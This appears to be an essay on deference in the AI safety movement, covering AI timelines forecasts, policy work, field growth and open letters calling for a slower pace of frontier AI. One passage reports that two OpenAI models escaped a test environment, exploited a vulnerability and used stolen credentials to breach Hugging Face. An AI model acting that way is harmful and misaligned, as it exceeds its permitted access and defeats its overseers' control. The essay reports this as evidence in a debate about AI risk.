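Another reader took Dai to mean that people had trusted the wrong person, not that they had deferred too much. TsviBT disagreed with this reading because Dai's first comment had urged people to judge for themselves. But Dai did suggest that Yudkowsky was better at explaining the strategic background than at choosing a strategy, and that people had mistakenly trusted him on both.

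Part of the fault would have been following one person, even if that person was the best strategist available. An excellent leader will still miss things, so finding a better one would not be enough. Suppose a very good strategist has an 80% chance of recognising a valuable approach. If everyone follows her, there is a 20% chance that nobody works on it. If people instead divide themselves among five weaker strategists, each with an independent 60% chance of recognising it, the chance that all five miss it is only about 1%.

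Deferring openly, as TsviBT recommends, might not have prevented this, since researchers could have named Yudkowsky as their reason and kept working on decision theory. It would have helped more directly if researchers had been more open, as he also suggests, to approaches they didn't want to pursue themselves, including ones they couldn't evaluate or doubted would work.

### Would policy work have succeeded before 2023?

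Neglecting policy may not have been a mistake at the time. Few politicians took an interest in AI risk before OpenAI released ChatGPT in late November 2022. One reader of McLean's results argued that the early rationalists were so bad at politics that any attempt to influence policy would probably have failed and might have done harm.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes how people in the field kept quiet partly because they feared that publicity would start a race towards superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Nick Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence* introduced a wide audience to the danger but also helped motivate the founding of OpenAI.

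These are good reasons not to have launched a mass campaign in 2015, but weaker reasons for having so few people learn how governments work. If technical results grow with the square root of the number of researchers, as assumed earlier, moving a tenth of researchers into policy would have reduced those results by only about 5%. Those people could have studied export controls or safety regulation without publicity and been ready to advise politicians when they became interested.

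If the movement had prepared more people for policy work, they might have helped governments write better rules in 2023, or their proposals might have been out of date by then. Sticking to technical research didn't keep the movement from contributing to an AI race. Concern about safety played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, and five of McLean's interviewees thought it was probably bad that these companies exist. The movement probably prepared too few people for policy work, but taste, caution and a lack of political skill explain this at least as well as deference does.

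As of 2026, policy work has become a substantial part of the field, though much of it still relies on what Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* calls an "inside game" of working behind the scenes. Public campaigning is small but growing. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, have turned from research to public outreach, and in February they met Senator Bernie Sanders. A protest outside Anthropic's office the following month drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people. By comparison, Leading the Future, a network of pro-industry political funds, has reported raising more than $75 million.

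Members disagree about how far to take the campaigning. The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a popular movement would adopt everybody's complaints about AI and drop the issue of extinction, and that it could damage the field's reputation for expertise. Alex McCoy, of the advocacy group Humans First, replies that Congress will legislate anyway and will listen to whichever groups have organised. Transformer cites a 2025 poll in which existential risk came last among the public's worries about AI. This could suggest that a mass movement would lose interest in extinction, as Leicht fears, or that the field needs allies, as McCoy might argue.

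This open disagreement is healthier than the earlier neglect. But if members now take up campaigning mainly because Yudkowsky has, they could make the same kind of mistake in the opposite direction.

### The forecast of 2050

Cotra wrote the Bioanchors report in 2020, after Open Philanthropy asked her to estimate when human-level AI would arrive. The funder probably held most of the money in the field at the time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, so its beliefs mattered a great deal. The report was about "transformative AI", meaning software that could speed up world economic growth about tenfold, to 20% or 30% a year. Her method had three steps:

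1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system, using comparisons with biology such as the computing capacity of a human brain.
2. Estimate how quickly developers' effective computing power would grow, as they spent more, chips became cheaper and algorithms became more efficient.
3. Find the year when the second figure reaches the first.

Her median was about 2050. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from 2026, credits the report with predicting that AI would improve mainly through more computation, and with roughly foreseeing how much companies would spend on it. The biggest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. Because of this and some smaller errors, the forecast implied that effective computing power would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

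A difference like that can move the date by about a decade. If transformative AI needs a trillion times the effective computing power of 2020, reaching that level takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and about 12 years at 10.7-fold.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other part of the model, and her estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition. At least one critic noticed this weakness, which wasn't visible to anyone who had borrowed only the date.

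In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of its arriving by 2036 from about 15% in the report to 35%. Two months later, the forum survey described earlier found that people deferred to her on timelines more than to anyone else. Any of them still quoting 2050 would have been using an estimate she had already revised.

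### What the forecast changed

Yudkowsky (2025) makes the harshest claim about the consequences in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*. He believes that until ChatGPT, Open Philanthropy's funding depended on two bad estimates, a median of at least 30 years until AGI and a chance of ruin below 10%. He recalls its staff telling him to expect decisions about MIRI's grants to rest on roughly these views. He asked people who knew better to correct him.

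Several people tried to answer Yudkowsky. One, who had worked at a research centre funded by Open Philanthropy, agreed that in 2020 the organisation estimated a timeline of something like 30 years and a risk of about 10%. But this person thought the estimates made little difference to grants for technical research, because people usually aim their work at scenarios where AI comes soon, which are easier to influence. Another claimed that most of the funder's AI safety money went to work aimed at shorter timelines and higher risks than the official estimates.

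If a project is useful only if transformative AI hasn't arrived by 2036, it had an 85% chance of being in time on Cotra's first forecast and a 65% chance on her second. Her median moved ten years earlier, but the project's expected value fell by less than a quarter. A funder would drop such a project only if funding it had already been a close decision.

Most of these replies came from people who had worked with Open Philanthropy or thought well of it, and Yudkowsky's organisation had wanted its money, so neither side is neutral. The replies cover research more than public persuasion. The first person didn't know whether Open Philanthropy had been unwilling to fund work to tell the public that AI might come soon, but couldn't recall many such projects being ready in 2020.

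The same person said that some communities did defer to Open Philanthropy on AI timelines, more because of its reputation for good thinking than because of its money. Rationalists deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons, and both groups tended to underestimate how much they deferred. Open Philanthropy seems to have known that this deference was a danger. One of its employees once refused to give researchers an opinion on a question, in case the researchers adopted it to please the employee.

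Not everyone expected long timelines, either. When Yudkowsky posted the same challenge on the Effective Altruism Forum, Toby Ord replied that he had run an exercise in 2017 in which eight people, mostly well-known staff of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, drew their forecasts for AGI without seeing one another's. Their medians ranged from 2024 to 2079, but five of the eight, including Ord's (2034), fell between 2032 and 2035. People who work together talk, so these weren't eight independent opinions, but they show that a member in 2020 could have found experienced people who expected AGI much sooner than 2050.

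Some of those people didn't share their views publicly. A commenter recalled a confidential 2018 talk by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. They wanted to take short timelines seriously but feared that saying so openly would attract others to AI without convincing them of the danger. Members who deferred to published opinions may therefore have adopted longer timelines than some insiders held.

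If members had made their own AI forecasts, many might still have predicted late dates, since forecasters outside the movement also expected slow progress. The people most likely to have been harmed by the 2050 forecast were those who planned their careers around it, for example by starting long training that would leave them little time to use their skills, though nobody appears to have counted them.

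### AGI within a decade

TsviBT thinks members now defer to others on short timelines. In *The problem of graceful deference*, he writes that most resources for reducing existential risk are allocated on the presumption that AGI is less than ten years away. He calls this consensus "somewhat overconfident" and "somewhat unreal", because fewer people than it seems hold the view for their own reasons.

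AI 2027, the best-known short-timeline forecast, supports the charge of unreality to some extent. In its scenario, companies fully automate coding in early 2027 and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) explains that the overall timeline was close to the median of the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, when the team began writing. Lifland, a co-author, had a median of 2030 for a similar coding milestone. A reader who took 2027 as the team's shared prediction would have adopted a belief that Lifland didn't hold.

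Yudkowsky also disliked the title, because he expected it to hurt the field's credibility once 2027 came. He kept quiet because he thought complaining would have no effect. One of the authors replied that they had asked for his advice early on and would probably have changed the title if he had objected. Readers at the time could easily have mistaken his silence for agreement.

It is harder to judge whether the short forecasts are overconfident, because most of their important dates haven't passed. The AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, has been grading the predictions that can already be checked. Its *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that progress on measurable quantities had been about 65% as fast as predicted. Scores on one coding benchmark reached 74.5% by mid-2025, below the predicted 85%, while OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly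 above the predicted $18 billion. Most of the descriptive predictions, such as that coding agents would be useful but unreliable, were on schedule.

AI Futures Project's timelines lengthened during 2025 and have since shortened again. According to its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. A company has an automated coder once it would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

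By August, the project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put progress at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. This doesn't necessarily mean that progress sped up, because the project had removed some old predictions from the calculation, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. The project also acknowledged some misses. The scenario had China merging its AI projects into a national effort by mid-2026, which doesn't appear to have happened, and the project's largest numerical error was in predicting how much the public would care about AI.

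The authors graded their own work, but other results don't suggest that they were wildly wrong. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight major predictions from another forecast of AGI by 2027. It finds three on track, one clearly wrong and four that are open or too early to judge. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra admits that her January forecasts for software engineering in 2026 looked much too conservative within a couple of months.

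AI 2027 predicted faster progress than has occurred so far, though it has been more accurate than a forecast of 2050 would have been. Its hardest prediction, that automated coding will lead to superintelligence within a year, is still untested and could be wrong even if the scenario is roughly right about revenue and coding. The decade that TsviBT mentions has also barely begun, so his charge of overconfidence may take years to settle.

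### Deference inside a forecast

Kokotajlo's latest forecast shows the openness TsviBT asks for. In one of his methods, he starts from the estimate that AI currently doubles the speed at which engineers write code, and assumes that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He tracks the speed-up minus one, which would have to grow from 1 to 19, or about 4.2 doublings. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggest that each doubling takes about 3.6 months, or 15 months in total. Kokotajlo uses 5 months per doubling, or 21 in total, and explains that he is "partly deferring" to Lifland and another researcher who think the growth is slower.

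Deferring to his colleagues makes his date about six months later, and anyone who distrusts their judgement can remove that shift. It also means his forecast and Lifland's aren't fully independent.

The update uses three methods, based on coding speed, company revenue and the length of tasks that AI can complete. Kokotajlo was struck that all three gave him nearly the same date, and became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three. The authors tried not to look at the results while choosing, and they acknowledge that they may still have favored numbers that fit their existing beliefs. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if three people working independently had each used one method.

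### Errors in opposite directions

The movement's timelines seem to have erred in both directions. In 2017 a couple of leading safety researchers were arguing, wrongly, that AGI would arrive within five years. The forecast of 2050 now looks too late, and AI 2027 has so far predicted events too early. If members were simply prone to alarm, nearly all their dates should have been too early, whereas mostly following prominent forecasters could produce a shared error in either direction, depending on whom they follow.

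Other explanations fit the pattern too. Language models improved greatly after 2020, and people who had never deferred to anyone would also have shortened their timelines. Parts of the movement also disagreed with each other. While Open Philanthropy was working with a median of about 2050, Yudkowsky had an even-odds bet that AI would kill everyone by the start of 2030. A move from long to short timelines could partly reflect one group gaining influence over another. If AGI arrives in the next few years, the current consensus won't have been an error.

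Yudkowsky suspects instead that Open Philanthropy settled on whatever opinions would draw the least contempt from people it cared about. On this account, those people thought short AI timelines sounded foolish before ChatGPT and very long ones sounded foolish afterwards. Social pressure could then have caused the errors even if nobody thought others knew better.

Dated forum posts could help separate these explanations. If members mainly respond to evidence, their forecasts should move when companies release surprising new models. If they mainly defer, their forecasts should also move when a leading forecaster changes her mind in a month with no such release. Cotra published her revision at the start of August 2022, about four months before ChatGPT, so the posts from those months would be a good place to start.

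## What shared priorities appear to have gained

Members of the movement worried about advanced AI years before most experts did. They built up a field to work on it, and the heads of leading AI companies have since signed public statements about the danger. Supporters of shared priorities can count these developments as benefits, but agreement on priorities deserves credit only for those that did some good and wouldn't have happened without it.

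### Expecting fast progress

In the essay *Effective Altruism Has Very Good Epistemics* (2026), a blogger who now works for the research organisation Forethought recalls trying to persuade his father and high-school classmates, about five years earlier, that AI alignment would be important. Most people he met doubted that AI would be a big deal, and he now considers the early sceptics "simply wrong."

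The record of outside forecasters supports him on the speed of progress. In 2022, 169 experts and superforecasters took part in a tournament on existential risk, and by mid-2025 their answers to 38 shorter-term questions could be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall. But both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more, as the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains. Language models scored much higher than the forecasters had predicted on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading.

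The institute now also surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and others. In late 2025 the median expert on the panel predicted that the best AI model would solve 14% of a set of very hard programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 33% of them soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress.

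A reader pointed out that this result is based on very few problems. Before GPT-5.2, the four best models had each solved one problem out of 15, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. So the best single score rose from 7% to 33%, but the share of problems solved by at least one model rose only from 20% to 33%.

Another forecast nearly came true during the survey. In April and May 2026, the panel predicted the longest software task that an AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert's answer was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey began. Before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The institute chose which results to highlight, but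 these errors are all in the same direction.

The panel still expects AGI much later than the movement's leaders do. Its median expert forecast is 2050, if AGI arrives this century, and its median superforecaster forecast is 2047. Half the leaders at the 2026 summit chose a year between 2031 and 2036. Part of the gap comes from the panel's definition, which requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation and cost no more than five times as much as human labour.

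Panelists also had to predict when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which isn't quite the same as predicting when AGI will exist. Readers of the institute's *Introducing LEAP* caught a similar problem in an earlier survey. The average expert had predicted that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI progress had been rapid, but the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. It later corrected the wording.

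If AI keeps surprising the panel, the panel's forecast dates will probably move closer to the leaders'. That wouldn't prove the leaders right, since the movement's own forecasts have sometimes been too early and sometimes too late.

It is also unclear how much deference contributed to the movement's foresight. A few people, such as Yudkowsky and Bostrom, took advanced AI seriously when hardly anyone else did. Members who adopted the idea from them contributed labour and money, but didn't make the prediction more accurate. The pioneers were also wrong about much of how advanced AI would develop. Yudkowsky, for example, was wrong about how much computing power it would take.

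### What fast progress doesn't settle

The AI risk arguments depend on speed, and also on the claims that AI systems will act outside their instructions and that this could well end in extinction.

The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 is evidence that systems will act outside their instructions. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes OpenAI's account, in which two of the company's models escaped from a closed environment during a cybersecurity test, found an unknown vulnerability that let them reach the internet, and used stolen credentials to enter Hugging Face's systems. Members of the movement had long warned that an AI might pursue an objective by means its developers never intended. But someone could have predicted that a model would cheat on a test without believing that it would try to take over. Hugging Face also detected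 and contained the intrusion by itself.

Such evidence can give people good reason to worry more while leaving their disagreement about the last step of the argument unchanged. Suppose Hana thinks there is a 50% chance of fast progress, a 50% chance that AI systems will seriously exceed their instructions if progress is fast, and a 5% chance of extinction if both happen. Her overall estimate is 1.25%, and it rises to 5% if events convince her completely of the first two claims. Ivan agrees with her about everything except the last step, which he puts at 80%, so the same events raise his estimate from 20% to 80%.

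The forecasters who debated AI risk for the Forecasting Research Institute in 2023 were in a similar position, since both sides expected very capable AI by 2100. Most of the sceptics were superforecasters. Superforecasters have since done badly at predicting AI benchmarks, which is a reason to trust the sceptics' 0.12% estimate of the chance of catastrophe somewhat less. That doesn't make the concerned group's 20% estimate correct, because no benchmark measures whether people could recover from losing control of an AI system.

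The blogger is right about sceptics who thought AI would never amount to much, but those who expected powerful AI and doubted that it would kill everyone may still be correct.

### A bigger field

The AI safety field grew from about 400 full-time workers in 2022 to about 1,100 in 2025, or roughly 40% a year. Some of the new staff trained in fellowships such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced researchers for a few months.

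At that rate of growth, delaying newcomers would have left the field considerably smaller. If each of them had spent two years checking the AI risk arguments before starting work, the field in 2025 would have had about 560 people, the same as two years earlier. If checking had taken six months, it would have had about 930. These figures assume that everyone still joined, but some would have decided that the arguments were weak and gone elsewhere, which would have been no loss if they were right.

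Nanda, who now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind, started in the field before he had finished checking the arguments for AI risk. Nobody seems to have surveyed a large sample of researchers on how far they had examined those arguments before taking their first job in the field. But many of them could have treated AI risk as a working assumption and checked it while they worked, without first adopting anyone else's belief.

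The field's funding depended on far fewer people. Open Philanthropy began to treat AI risk as a much more serious problem in 2016, after Holden Karnofsky, who then led it, changed his mind. One person with a large budget can spend months examining an argument, so a whole movement didn't have to defer for the field to be funded. People still had to apply for the grants, and shared priorities probably helped bring in applicants.

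ChatGPT is the main rival explanation for the growth. It made AI look important to millions of people who had never heard of effective altruism, so some researchers would have moved into safety anyway. Comparing the field with AI ethics would help separate ChatGPT's effect from the movement's. If AI ethics grew just as fast over the same years without a comparable movement behind it, publicity probably explains most of the growth in safety research. The field could also triple in size without making a catastrophe less likely.

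Critics also say that the same attention drew talented people into building AI. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that many of its recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this but suspects that some candidates praise the practice just to fit in, which would give rivals a false idea of how much it matters. He objects more to Anthropic racing to build superintelligence, which he says pushes other companies to race too.

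The size of this effect depends on what those recruits would have done otherwise. Someone who would have joined Google adds little to the race by choosing Anthropic, while someone who would have become a doctor adds more. The charge is hard to dismiss, because a newcomer who has learned only that AI is the most important problem has a reason to work at an AI company whether or not the work makes AI safer. Knowing the arguments behind the priority would help her judge whether it does.

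### A sentence about extinction

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other large risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of people signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who pioneered the neural networks behind modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

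Signatories had to agree that the risk was real and that reducing it was a priority, but someone who put the chance of extinction at 1% could sign alongside someone who put it at 50%. Hinton and Bengio had made their careers outside the movement, so their signatures were better evidence that the AI risk arguments can persuade informed outsiders than two members' signatures would have been.

The statement didn't commit anyone to anything, and the companies whose leaders signed it kept building more powerful models. That November, Britain held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where governments acknowledged that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm. ChatGPT had already made AI a political issue, so it is hard to say how much the statement contributed.

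Later campaigners asked for more. CAIS's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* describes an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Over 50,000 people had signed it. CAIS considers them the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety, including religious leaders, five Nobel laureates, and political figures from both left and right. Such a varied group must have had very different reasons for signing.

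### A request for the means to slow down

The statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared on 28 July, days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. Its signatories, all employees of leading AI companies, warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond people's ability to understand or control the results. They didn't ask anyone to slow down yet, but they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" that progress.

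An early copy of the letter had 1,171 names, and within days the count reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison. Amodei signed, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. One early tally, based on employee numbers from LinkedIn, found that about 10% of Anthropic's staff had signed, along with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. Most employees didn't sign, though some may never have seen the letter or may have feared for their jobs.

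The signatories of the open letter held very different views. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was in a "deadly race" and had to slow down to survive. His colleague Dean Ball didn't know whether slowing down would ever be necessary, but thought it negligent not to have a plan. A third OpenAI employee opposed stopping altogether. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* praises the wording because people who agreed with the request could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks.

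John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter would help establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. People in the ten-person project described earlier needed this kind of confidence in one another. A company that would slow down if its rivals did can now see that senior people at those rivals want that option too.

Limiting a letter to a request that all signatories share has a drawback, however. Nate Soares of MIRI complained that the letter understated the danger. In his view, experts disagree about whether AI's chance of destroying civilisation is 2–20% or above 90%, and readers couldn't guess this from the statement that a better future "is not guaranteed." He also thought readers would take "emerging risks" to mean today's security breaches, while many signatories meant something far worse. Mowshowitz agreed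 that the phrase was deliberately ambiguous, but thought that was the right choice.

The organisers could have reduced this ambiguity by asking each signatory for a private estimate of the risk and publishing the estimates anonymously. Readers would then have learned how worried the signatories were as well as how many had signed, and the signatories would not have needed to agree on a number.

The movement doesn't deserve all the credit for the letter. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, the company helped shape the letter's language. A company that fears falling behind if it slows down alone has a commercial reason to want rules that bind everyone. The breach had also alarmed people unfamiliar with the movement's arguments. But a little under half of the early signatures came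 from Anthropic, a company founded partly out of concern about safety. The movement may have contributed to the race while also influencing some of the people now asking for a way to slow it.

The letter quickly prompted more detailed proposals. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) spent most of a week working out how the United States could slow AI development at home. In *How to pace the US frontier*, they argued that this would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from. In September Amodei published an essay calling for a slower pace. White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development* that other major developers backed him while policymakers remained divided. Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. By December, Mowshowitz wrote that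 the companies had only partly kept this promise, in part because they wanted to protect their intellectual property.

Governments have done less. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports that the two countries agreed in September to hold talks by November. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, the US Treasury secretary later said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this. The agreement has little to do with how fast companies develop AI, and Trump opposes anything that would "control or stifle" the technology.

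Congress could act without the president's support, but overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 representatives after the 2026 elections. Even if they all voted for a bill, it would need 11 more senators and up to 40 more representatives to override a veto. Wiblin expects narrower measures, such as protecting AI models from theft, to have a better chance.

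The tools for slowing AI are still missing. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* finds countless proposals, but observes that nobody knows exactly what pacing would look like. So far the letter has shown that people with different beliefs can make a request together, which is easier than carrying out a plan together. They may need to share more beliefs to agree on who must slow down, by how much and for how long.

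### Good results and good reasoning

People can reach a good result by reasoning badly. *Epistemics part 1*, which opens a critical series about effective altruism on the blog Reflective Altruism, quotes the Victorian philosopher W. K. Clifford on believing things without enough evidence. In the same essay, Clifford imagines a shipowner who talks himself into believing an old ship is safe and sends it to sea full of emigrants. Clifford considers him just as guilty if the ship arrives safely as if it sinks, because he had no right to his belief on the evidence he had.

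Garfinkel has raised a similar worry about the movement. Looking back on the years around 2017, he thought members had deferred too much and should have put more effort into criticising the classic AI risk arguments soon after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out. Many of the arguments that later led members to expect more gradual progress could have appeared a decade earlier. But he also thought the movement might have set roughly the right priorities anyway, because so few people were working on AI risk at the time. He wrote that members should still be nervous if it had done so with badly calibrated beliefs.

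Another member remembered those years differently in most respects, but he also recalled some bizarre deference. People would spend a long time interpreting a short, cryptic remark they had heard third-hand from some supposed authority. At one point those around him were agitated because "people at OpenAI" expected AGI soon, though it wasn't clear who these people were or how soon they meant.

Garfinkel's nervousness makes sense because later decisions depend more on how large the risk is. When almost nobody works on a problem, someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 50% can both conclude that more people should. But whether to delay a medical breakthrough by several years to slow AI down may depend on which of them is right. Carelessness about the number that did not prevent a good decision in 2017 could therefore lead the movement to a bad one now.

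The Forethought blogger thinks the leaders' judgement has earned people's trust. He used to wonder whether the movement's main ideas had spread because they were accurate or just because they were catchy. Then he got to know some of the leaders and found them brilliant and meticulous. When he brings the philosopher William MacAskill an argument he has been thinking about for days, MacAskill often raises strong objections the blogger never considered. He also credits Toby Ord with the best arguments against an imminent intelligence explosion, although Ord thinks one is reasonably likely. He concedes that members hold many beliefs for "largely sociological reasons", and that some have picked up implausible ideas from the rationalists and hold them with extreme confidence.

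This is better evidence about the process than a list of correct predictions would be, because it concerns how the leaders treat objections, but it is still the impression of someone who works among them. He also points out that leaders form their judgements in groups, and that crowds tend to be wiser than individuals. Discussion can expose mistakes, as MacAskill's objections did. But crowds lose some of their advantage over individuals when people see one another's answers before giving their own, as the Estimize forecasters did.

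His list of successes is weaker evidence. Suppose a good process gets big questions right 80% of the time and a poor one 50%. Someone who starts out thinking the movement is equally likely to have either should be 62% confident that it has the good one after one success, and 80% after three. But these figures hold only if the successes are independent and somebody chose the questions before knowing the answers. The blogger chose AI and pandemics afterwards. He also excuses the movement's trust in Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire and donor who turned out to be a fraud, because most other people trusted him too, but it belongs in a fair record as a miss.

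He also counts it as a success that many members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a top global priority. A commenter objected that longtermism is a commitment about values, so members can't cite accepting it as proof that they reason well. The commenter also complained that people in the movement put made-up numbers into simple models and present the frightening results as forecasts. Another commenter replied that rough numbers can still be useful as long as nobody claims they are rigorous.

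The leaders could build a fairer record by publishing dated predictions with their reasons and letting someone outside the movement choose which ones to grade. The reasons matter because a leader who predicted fast progress from growing computing power, and was right, has shown more understanding than one who guessed the same date. Members would also learn which subjects each leader is good at, which would help them decide when to defer.
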